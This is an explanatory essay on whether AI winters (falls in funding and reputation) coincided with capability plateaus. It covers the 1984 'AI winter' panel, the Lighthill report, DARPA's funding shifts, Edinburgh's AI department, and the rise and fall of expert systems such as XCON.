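# AI winters and capability plateaus: does a collapse of hype stop progress in machine learning?

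## What is the difference between an AI winter and a capability plateau?

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI), together with a fall in interest and in the field's reputation. A capability plateau is a period in which the best AI systems improve little or not at all on a fixed set of tasks. Budgets, investment totals and press coverage show whether there is a winter, but only repeated tests of the systems can show a plateau. Histories of AI usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, and many assume that progress stopped when funding fell.

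Some definitions of an AI winter include a slowdown in progress. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, define a winter as a period of reduced "funding, interest, and progress", so a winter slows progress by definition. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) leaves out money and describes something closer to a plateau. In its definition, a family of methods enters a "winter regime" when at least two of three limits bind at once, on what the methods can represent, on the computation they need, and on their statistical reliability. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), by contrast, models a cycle of investment and demand in which each boom and each bust is generally larger than the one before. Winters and plateaus need separate definitions before we can find out how far they have coincided.

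### Methods and inputs

Symbolic AI dominated the field's first decades. In this approach, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer either derives conclusions from them by logic or searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. An expert system is a symbolic program that encodes a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known one, XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the computer maker DEC, and it turned customers' orders into manufacturing configurations. People had to write each of the 480 rules in its first release.

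In machine learning, a program improves from data instead of following rules written for the task. To build a spam filter, an engineer chooses a learning method and collects messages that people have already sorted. The program then finds which words and senders go with spam. More data usually makes a better filter, so machine learning can benefit from cheap storage and the growth of the web, even though AI budgets pay for neither.

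A neural network is a learning system made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. During training, the computer compares the network's output for each example with the right answer and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Today's chatbots use this approach, which is also known as connectionism. But in the 1980s, Haigh notes, the major AI textbooks dealt entirely with symbolic methods. When "artificial intelligence" lost its good reputation, the term mostly referred to symbolic AI.

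Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Chips and electricity cost money, so compute is the most direct link between funding and capability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the computing power behind notable AI models has grown roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. Estimates of its speed are imprecise. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, cites an estimate for image recognition that the compute needed for a given result halves every 4 to 25 months. Over two years, that would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 64 at the fast end of the range and just under 2 at the slow end. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better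 algorithms, so a laboratory that uses three times the compute on a method twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Algorithmic progress might outlast a funding cut that ends the growth of compute, because a new idea can cost far less than a data centre, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. AI Magazine published the transcript a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). At the time of the panel, companies were rushing into expert systems, and DARPA, the US defence research agency and the main early funder of AI, had just begun a large programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative.

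Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government computing programme that had alarmed American politicians, goes nowhere. Every start-up fails, and large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the prospect that soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet. He did not think his scenario likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

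Later accounts disagree about who spoke, and some credit the warning to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who was not on the panel. He comes up in the transcript only because the first panellist, M. Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine, mentioned him while describing another meeting that week. The other speakers were Roger Schank of Yale, Ron Ohlander of DARPA (whose name is missing from the printed byline), B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, and John McDermott, the designer of XCON.

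They disagreed about whether a winter was coming. Ohlander expected a shakeout among expert-system companies but thought government funding would hold steady. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech-understanding research in the late 1970s, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil". Chandrasekaran foresaw "an AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

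Schank, the gloomiest, described a research slowdown in the middle of a boom, and he blamed it partly on too much money. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. Start-ups and corporate AI groups were hiring people who might otherwise have worked on hard problems, and Schank warned that the field would enter the "dark ages" if nobody did the science.

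### From disappointment to the end of research

Retellings of the panel often describe a chain reaction in which researchers grow pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends, but these steps are different kinds of events.

Disappointment is partly technical and partly social because it depends on how far a program falls short of the promises made for it. A program can therefore improve every year and still disappoint. The steps from disappointment to bad press and then to budget cuts are social. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared instead that big companies would staff AI groups with people who had little training in AI, that the groups would produce less than expected, and that company presidents would complain to top Defense Department officials.

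John McDermott doubted that disappointment led to cuts. He considered four things customers might misjudge: which tasks the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case he thought the customer would learn better and keep paying. One listener replied that companies which trained their staff with a book and a tutorial did have high hopes, and that it was unwise to dismiss them. The collapse of the expert-system market a few years later supports the listener's view.

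Whether budget cuts end research depends partly on people, who can change employers or rename their projects, and partly on access to machines for experiments. People who retell this history also assume that systems stop improving when there is less research. That technical claim is the one in dispute. Published methods remain available after a budget cut, and chips can get faster for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

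*NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises three causes that the computer scientist James Hendler later gave for the AI winter of the 1980s. The US government had reduced its funding of AI research in the 1970s. Researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, in favour of topics that had made less progress. The hardware for running AI programs had also become much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power within research. The first two causes are social, but the third is a technical advance, so on Hendler's account better technology helped bring on the winter.

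A plateau can also cause a winter. Grunewald thinks a new winter would most likely begin when AI systems stop becoming more useful, for example because larger models no longer bring gains or good training data runs out. *Toward a new AI winter?* lists technological stagnation as a possible trigger, along with disillusionment and regulatory shocks. An overlap between a winter and a plateau therefore does not show that the winter caused the plateau, since the systems may have stalled before funding was cut.

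### How to measure each one

Grunewald defines an AI winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and he gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030. In the discussion under his post, he conceded that the threshold was "pretty inclusive (maybe too much so)", because investment could halve without it looking like a winter. He uses railways to show that a technology may still have large effects after a crash in prices. British railway shares lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the railways still transformed the country.

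Recent figures support his concession. Stanford HAI's total for corporate investment in AI, which includes mergers and share offerings, fell 44% from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, just short of the 50% in Grunewald's test. By 2025 the total had reached $581.7 billion. Half of that would be about $291 billion, more than in any year before 2025 except 2021. A fall that met Grunewald's test today could therefore leave AI companies with more new money than they had in 2024, so a steep fall must also last to count as a winter.

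The choice of data matters too. Grunewald mentions a 49% fall in corporate investment from 2014 to 2015, but the Stanford series shows a rise of about a third. That series begins only in 2013 and leaves out government grants, on which AI research depended in the 1970s. Historians of the earlier winters therefore have to work from agency budgets, company failures and membership lists.

The matching test for a plateau is that the best available system shows no material gain on fixed tasks over a stated period. Grunewald's post gives a small example of such a comparison. About two years before he wrote, a tester asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to sort lists of ten single-digit numbers. It failed in all 50 attempts, and succeeded in 2 of 50 when the tester rephrased the request. Grunewald gave ChatGPT the same kind of task in 2023, and it succeeded all five times. Five trials on one easy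 task prove little about AI in general, but this comparison has a constant task and known test dates, which most claims about stagnation lack.

A broader measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The think tank CFG reports a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled every seven months for six years. At that pace, the length grows nearly elevenfold in two years. If it only doubled in that time, progress would have slowed sharply without reaching a plateau. OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) also distinguishes a plateau from a slowdown, with one scenario called "Progress Stalls" and another called "Progress Slows".

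People often mistake flat test scores or long gaps between product launches for a capability plateau. Scores may flatten because the best systems already answer nearly everything on the test, even if the systems are still improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of this problem, known as benchmark saturation. One reader of Grunewald's post saw a slowdown because GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, which had come about a year after its predecessor. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had released several improved models between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

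### Four combinations

With separate tests, money and capability can move in four combinations:

| | Capability rising | Capability flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Money rising** | 2025: corporate AI investment more than doubled while models kept improving. | From 1983: Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, received over $500 million and did not achieve its founder's vision. |
| **Money falling** | 2021–2023: corporate AI investment fell by 44% while ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. | Around 1990: customers gave up expert systems, which had proved costly to maintain. |

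Only the two cases in the left-hand column are clear. Cyc was a single project, and it may have made gains even though it failed to meet its grand aim. We would need separate evidence to tell whether expert systems had stopped improving by 1990 or had only stopped selling. The years 2021 to 2023 show that capability can rise while investment falls, but the fall was short and began from a record high, so it is weak evidence of what a decade of scarce funding would do.

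### Why the dates differ

Most writers agree that a winter began in the late 1980s, but they agree on little else. When Haigh wrote his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Wikipedia dated the winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Other accounts extend the second winter to 2000. Haigh rejects the first winter and extends the second into "a two-decade slump" that lasted until about 2010. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen put 16 published charts of AI's history on one scale, from +10 (the height of summer) to −10 (the depth of winter), and combined them. The combined chart shows a winter from 1995 to 2010.

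The disagreement comes largely from what each writer counts. The 1974 date reflects government grants, which shrank at leading laboratories after the Lighthill report in Britain and a change in US law on military research. Haigh instead counts members of the main American computing society's AI group, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. By that measure there was no winter. The 1987 date fits the market for expert systems and DARPA's decision at the end of that year to abandon its autonomous vehicle.

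Haigh bases the late end date on two signs of AI's reputation. In Google's collection of digitised English texts, "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak, and still falling. The committees that choose the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, passed over AI every year from 1995 to 2010. Both signs depend on the AI label, so they miss work that had dropped it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's scale has a similar limit. It sets every chart's highest point to +10 and its lowest to −10, however deep the dip, so the result reflects how later authors drew the past. The pattern also varied by country. Haigh mentions that in South Korea both publications and funding for AI rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

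None of these dates rests on a test of what the programs of the time could do.

### Two rival claims

One view is that progress continues through AI winters. Researchers find other employers and other names for their work, and methods and chips keep improving. On this view, a winter mainly damages the reputation of the term "AI". Haigh offers a starting point for this view, reporting that research on neural networks continued from the 1980s under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. If this view is right, performance on fixed tasks should have risen during the winters at about the same pace as before.

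The opposing view is that progress depends on funding, which pays for computers, salaries and training new researchers. CFG lists capital among the inputs whose limits could cause a plateau, along with compute, data, algorithms and system design. *Toward a new AI winter?* recommends public funding for basic research during downturns on similar grounds. If this view is right, performance should have flattened after the cuts, especially in the areas that lost the most funding. The effect might have taken years to appear, since a doctorate in Schank's laboratory took five to six years in 1984. The winters may also have slowed progress without stopping it, in which case we would need to estimate how many years they delayed it.

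## Did the funding cuts of the 1970s stop AI research?

The cuts of the 1970s are the earliest test of whether progress in AI depends on funding. Research continued in both Britain and the United States. Britain's research council lost confidence in AI after one critical report, and the country started no large AI programme until 1983. In the United States, by contrast, the main funder kept paying the leading university laboratories but wanted more military results from them.

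### The Lighthill report

British university research in AI relied on the Science Research Council, a public funding body, and the two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Donald Michie had started the Edinburgh group in 1963, and by 1973 its robot, Freddy II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts. But Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) recounts that the senior researchers had disagreed about the aims of AI from the start, and that the council knew of their quarrels. Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost.

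The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent review. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, had no expertise in AI and spent 39 working days on the review. Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered him at the start. Haigh goes further in his Communications of the ACM column, writing that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Given this background, the report's verdict is weak evidence that AI programs had stopped improving, and its technical argument has to be judged separately.

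The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973 with comments from four British scientists, together now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and of computer models of the brain. He objected to the work that was supposed to connect them, which he called "Building Robots". The label covered programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks as well as physical robots. Michie had divided the field in a similar way for the same council in 1965, and had included work linking computer science with the study of the brain. Lighthill thought this work had failed to connect them. He expected AI to split up within 25 years as its useful parts joined engineering and biology.

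The published report contains no costed list of cuts. Lighthill predicted that robot building would lose prestige first and money afterwards.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave one general technical reason for AI's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Many programs of the time solved problems by search. They listed the possible actions, then the actions possible after each of those, and so on until a sequence reached the goal. The sequences form a tree that branches at every step.

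Suppose a robot always has three possible actions. A program planning one step ahead has three sequences to check, and one planning two steps ahead has nine. The middle column below shows how quickly the number grows. The right-hand column shows the number when a rule of thumb lets the program ignore one bad action at every step.

| Steps ahead | Sequences with three actions per step | Sequences with two actions per step |
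|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 |

Faster hardware does little to offset this growth. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could search only about six steps further in the three-action tree. The rule of thumb, which AI researchers call a heuristic, cuts the 20-step search by a factor of more than 3,300.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but pointed out that people had to supply them. The best chess programs played as well as a good English club player. He credited most of that success to the people who had written the formula for scoring positions, and credited the computer only with speed. A program for a wider range of problems would also need more knowledge, which would bring back the combinatorial explosion because the program would have more facts to combine. Ten facts form 120 groups of three,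 while a hundred facts form 161,700. Lighthill therefore expected programs to succeed in narrow areas that people had described in detail, but wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main scientific aim, to study how problem solving works whether a person, an animal or a machine does it. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. He also corrected Lighthill on chess, saying experiments had shown that a program's choice of which moves to examine mattered more than its formula for scoring positions.

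But McCarthy conceded that some researchers had been over-optimistic about programs meant to solve any problem by proving theorems, and that nobody yet had a general way to represent knowledge in a computer. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining the mechanism. He judged that AI had so far been "only moderately successful". In 1973 he, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the event.

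McCarthy was right that Lighthill had misread the field's aims. But his reply did not refute Lighthill's main technical point, because McCarthy also thought programs could not acquire knowledge for themselves until researchers found better ways to represent it.

### Military money in the United States

Before Lighthill began his review, Congress had limited the basic research that the Defense Department could support. The Mansfield Amendment required such research to have "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, dates the change to 19 November 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973. Congress passed the amendment during the Vietnam War, when many people worried about the military's hold on universities.

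Until then DARPA had asked for little in return for its money. Haigh mentions reports that in the 1960s the agency spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. In 1969 a new head of DARPA's computing office, Lawrence Roberts, set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, and researchers soon had to write more reports and show more tangible results.

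DARPA later moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where the robot Shakey had been built. The agency also ended its speech-understanding programme in the mid-1970s. According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report contributed to the shift away from robotics by leading the Defense Department to set up a panel that raised some of the same questions. The AI researcher Saul Amarel disagreed, saying of the report that "it didn't affect this country".

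DARPA's AI funding for the three largest university programmes, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the council. The council's yearly tables of federal spending on AI start only in 1984, so they cannot show the size of any dip in the 1970s. For a rough comparison, DARPA's whole computing office had $15 million in 1965. In 1984 the agency spent about $78 million on AI alone, of which some $49 million went through the new Strategic Computing Initiative. Prices roughly tripled between those years. A collapse lasting into the 1980s therefore looks unlikely, although these figures could miss a few years of lower funding in the mid-1970s. The main change for the leading laboratories was in the kind of work DARPA would fund.

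### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that historians have focused too much on those few laboratories. He instead cites the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. That is about 23% a year, up from about 19% a year between 1969 and 1973, during what people usually consider the worst of the first winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

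Other evidence also suggests that the cuts did not stop AI research. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international AI conference. The field's founding workshop, 21 years earlier, had ten pioneers, according to the historian Pamela McCorduck. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. In 1979 researchers founded their own national association, which hosted the "AI winter" panel five years later.

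These figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but they don't measure results. Joining SIGART took far less commitment than running a laboratory. The group's bulletin later described part of the AI community as a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them, and some of the new members were probably such people. Conference registration is a better sign of active research, but a single year's figure cannot show growth.

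Haigh also argues that the winter story took hold because researchers from the hardest-hit institutions gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. These few institutions had received DARPA's big, informal contracts, so any slowdown hurt them most. But one insider, Nils Nilsson, later described the years from 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". He worked at SRI, where the cuts to robotics did real damage, and in 1973 he joined ten other American researchers in writing to Flowers about the Lighthill report. His decade includes the rush into expert systems in the early 1980s, so the word may fit its second half better than its first.

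McCorduck noted that the leading laboratories, at MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon, still dominated the 1977 conference. Haigh's conclusion is therefore well supported for the United States, but his membership figures come from an American society and do not show what happened in Britain.

### Edinburgh after the report

Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics after the report, and a smaller one in the United States. In Britain it lasted about a decade. Edinburgh held its own review in 1974 and decided to keep AI research, but it replaced the quarrelling groups with a single department. Michie moved to a separate unit, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another founder, left for Sussex. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024)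 calls the following years "a lean time" and reports that the department had only four academic staff by 1979.

That number somewhat overstates the damage. It leaves out Michie's unit, and two of the department's best-known theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, continued their research in the university's computer science department after moving there in 1979. But the department's recovery shows how important funding was. In 1983 the British government launched a large information technology scheme, the Alvey Programme, which the department used to expand from four academic staff to 15.

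In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill maintained that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". That year, two Cambridge scientists, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham's view carries weight because he had mostly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. The new structure may have ended the quarrels, but it left the department short of people and equipment.

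Britain suffered more partly because a loss of confidence at one civilian council could affect most of the country's AI research. American researchers depended heavily on DARPA, but the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and NASA also paid for some AI work. After the Mansfield Amendment, the National Science Foundation took over several of the Defense Department's basic research programmes in computer science. Britain therefore had something close to an AI winter in the 1970s, with less support for the field and damage to its reputation. In the United States, the losses fell mainly on particular projects and laboratories.

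### What symbolic AI achieved, and where it stalled

Some of Edinburgh's most influential work dates from the lean years after 1973, so research output did not simply follow funding. David Warren and colleagues wrote a compiler for Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. Their version made Prolog practical for wide use and strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. Alan Bundy's group used Prolog to write MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems. MECHO kept its search under control by reasoning about which method to try next, a direct response to the combinatorial explosion. Longuet-Higgins supervised a 1977 doctoral thesis on computer vision by Geoffrey Hinton, who became a pioneer of neural networks.

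Most of this work needed a shared computer and a few good people, but robotics needed much more and fared worse. Howe lists the department's main subjects between 1974 and 1983 as automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation. Robotics is missing from that list and became a main subject again only with the Alvey money. It did not stop entirely, because members of the Freddy team went on to develop a language for describing assembly tasks. Still, the pattern fits the view that cuts slow the most expensive research first.

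In the United States, Stanford researchers built working expert systems. DENDRAL, begun in 1965 with a NASA grant, worked out the likely structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For some classes of compounds it rivalled expert chemists, and Lighthill praised it as an excellent example of what detailed knowledge could do. Its successor MYCIN, developed at Stanford between 1972 and 1980, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections. It reached 69 percent accuracy on a set of test cases, according to Defense Media Network, a defence publisher. MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the program that applied them, so other researchers could replace them with rules about another subject. The commercial expert systems of the 1980s grew largely out of this design.

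These programs made progress in narrow areas. Attempts at broader ability went less well. The best known was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. SHRDLU stacked the blocks on command, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what was on the table now or earlier. The conversation became famous, and some researchers who had been losing faith in AI became optimistic again.

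Lighthill added a postscript to his report to explain why he did not share the optimism about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about blocks on a simulated table. He admired Winograd's thesis and thought it would change how psychologists studied language. But SHRDLU relied on detailed knowledge of the table to understand sentences, and the table was so simple that the program could settle ambiguities by proving which reading made sense. In a larger world, it would have to store and combine far more facts. Even with the blocks, a large computer could manage only a slow conversation. Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider range of subjects.

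Edinburgh's later language programs fit his forecast. In 1978 Anthony Davey published a program that described games of noughts and crosses and explained the strategic point of each move. A year later Richard Power described two simulated robots that talked to each other to agree on a plan, in a world of only a few objects. Both programs used language in ways SHRDLU had not, but neither could talk about a much larger world.

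A lack of money does not explain this limit. Lighthill described it in 1972, before anyone lost a grant because of his report, and SHRDLU came from MIT, which kept most of its DARPA funding.

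## What collapsed in the late 1980s, and had the technology already stalled?

Lighthill expected AI programs to succeed only in narrow areas that people had described in detail. In the 1980s companies built an industry on such programs, called expert systems, and most of it failed between 1987 and the early 1990s. Many of the systems still worked, but large sets of rules had become hard to maintain before funding fell. The companies that sold special AI computers failed because ordinary computers had caught up.

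### How an expert system works

XCON turned a customer's order for a DEC computer into diagrams showing technicians where each part went. A typical order had about 90 parts, and customers often left out something the machine needed. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

John McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes how the program worked. It kept a list of facts about the order and a separate store of if-then rules. It found every rule whose conditions matched the facts, carried out one of them, and started again with the changed facts. Three simplified rules in this style show the process:

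- **Rule A:** if a disk drive has no controller (the circuit board that connects it to the computer), add one to the order.
- **Rule B:** if a controller has no place and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
- **Rule C:** if a controller has no place and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.

Suppose the order lists one disk drive and one full cabinet. Only rule A matches, so the program adds a controller. Rule C then matches, and the program adds a cabinet. Rule B then puts the controller in the new cabinet, and the program stops because no rule matches any more. The sequence of steps follows from the rules' conditions and isn't written down by anyone, so an engineer can add a rule without deciding where in the program it belongs.

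The same freedom makes a large set of rules hard to change. Suppose DEC introduces a controller that takes up two slots, and an engineer changes rule B to require two free slots. An order then arrives with one slot free. Rule B does not match because it requires two slots, and rule C does not match because a slot is free. The program stops and leaves the controller out. To fix this, the engineer has to change rule C, which they had no obvious reason to look at.

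Three rules form three pairs that might interfere in this way, 772 rules form almost 300,000, and 6,200 rules form more than 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other. In 1980 only three other rules, on average, could follow any given XCON rule, but the engineer had to know which ones.

XCON avoided most of the search problem that Lighthill had described. A typical run had about 800 steps, with three possible next steps each time, which would normally cause a combinatorial explosion. McDermott put enough knowledge into the rules' conditions that the program almost never had to undo a step. The exception was arranging modules along one of the computer's data channels, where it sometimes had to try several sequences. This approach gave people more rules to write and keep consistent.

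### XCON's record

McDermott began in December 1978 with five or six days of instruction and two manuals. After four months he had fewer than 200 rules about DEC's computers, enough for the simplest orders. He spent the next four months showing the results to DEC's experts. When they found a mistake, he changed the rule responsible or split it in two. By June 1980 XCON had 772 rules, of which 480, the figure usually given, were about configuration itself.

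In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, the program configured all 50 correctly. Because the second test used the same orders, it showed that the corrections worked but not how XCON would do on new orders. Its later record is better evidence of that. Middlesex University reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy.

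Sources disagree about how much money this saved. Haigh's column on the AI bust in Communications of the ACM repeats DEC's boast of more than $40 million a year, which also covers a related system. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year, and some histories spread the $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year.

The difference matters because XCON was costly to maintain. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, eight times as many as in 1980, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. DEC was satisfied with XCON's performance but found it harder and harder to change, and began to rewrite it in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance. By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the team cost about $6 million a year. That is a small share of $40 million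 or $25 million a year, but it would offset nearly all of the lowest estimate.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. XCON started with close to that many rules and did useful work, but it grew past that number because DEC's products kept changing.

### From Lisp machines to Cyc

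In 1985 forecasters expected AI sales to grow sixfold in five years, from $719 million to $4.2 billion (forecast reproduced in Gaines, 2000, *Knowledge Science and Technology*). Computers made up just over half of the 1985 total, and expert systems about a tenth, or $74 million. Other histories report that companies spent more than a billion dollars on AI in 1985, but most of that went to their own AI departments.

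Specialized computers were the first part of the AI market to fail. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it fast. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems ran Lisp well for less money, and some desktop computers were as powerful as the Lisp machines. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year. Most commercial Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s, and Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field.

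DARPA's cuts began in the same year. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, which included work on chips and supercomputers, cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The agency had told Congress that the programme would have direct military uses, and it assumed expert systems, language programs and computer vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Jack Schwarz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI was not "the next wave". McCorduck wrote that he cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". Haigh says the programme's self-driving land vehicle project ended in late 1987, although other accounts say it survived Schwarz's cuts for a time.

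The initiative also funded DART, a successful program for planning military transport and supplies, which went into service in 1991, around the time of the Gulf War. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, reports DARPA's claim that AI logistics planners saved more money during Operation Desert Storm than the agency had invested in AI over decades. By another account, DART reached that point only by 1995. Both accounts credit AI with a very large saving, but the main claim comes from the agency that funded the research.

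In 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build machines that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. Work began in 1982 and ended in June 1992 without reaching those goals. The project had a decade and Japanese funding, so American budget cuts cannot explain why it fell short.

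Cyc never quite ended. Its founder, Doug Lenat, thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked everyday knowledge. He estimated that writing that knowledge down would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. An industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, paid for the project. Haigh puts its contribution at over $500 million and the number of researchers at 400. That many people would have finished the work in five years, yet Cyc was still far from its goal in 1994, when the consortium was breaking up and a private company took over the project. Either Lenat's estimate was much too low or Haigh's figures include other work at the consortium. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules.

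### Which came first?

The dates suggest that expert systems were in difficulty before most of the money left:

| Year | Money and interest | The systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Forecasters expect AI sales to grow sixfold by 1990. | XCON is in daily use at DEC. |
| 1986 | The main American AI conference attracts 110 exhibitors. | Researchers publish warnings about the limits of expert systems. |
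| 1987 | The Lisp machine market collapses and DARPA starts cutting. | XCON has about 6,200 rules, half of which change each year. |
| 1989 | The expert-system market is shrinking. | DEC needs 59 people to maintain its systems. |

The warnings of 1986 came from specialists. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained that programs that reasoned from basic facts were usually too slow for large practical problems, because each step achieved so little. Only researchers used them. Most practical systems relied on ready-made tactics supplied by human experts, and were limited to what they had been given.

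Few projects seem to have got even that far. In May 1987, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, called their program "one of a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. They had not done a survey, so their remark may understate the number. But they made it at the end of the boom, after companies had invested heavily for years.

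Cheaper workstations explain the end of the Lisp machine companies better than any fault in AI does, but they do not explain why expert-system software also stopped selling. Cheaper workstations should have helped the software companies, because customers no longer had to buy a special machine to run the software.

Defence budgets explain some of the rest. Haigh mentions cuts under President Reagan as one reason DARPA reduced its ambitions, and by the end of the decade the agency's leaders preferred fast numerical computing to AI. Those decisions hurt university laboratories but had less effect on the commercial market, since in the 1985 forecast government contracts made up only 13% of that year's sales and about 7% of sales in 1988.

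Management fashion clearly played a part too. Large companies set up AI groups because their rivals did, and a few months' experience was enough to get someone a well-paid job. But fashion does not explain why managers kept some new technologies and dropped others. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups with university connections sold both to the same kind of customer. Database companies such as Oracle prospered, but expert systems failed because most customers could not build up the skills to use them. The systems were meant to replace scarce experts, yet customers had to hire specialists who were also scarce to work with them.

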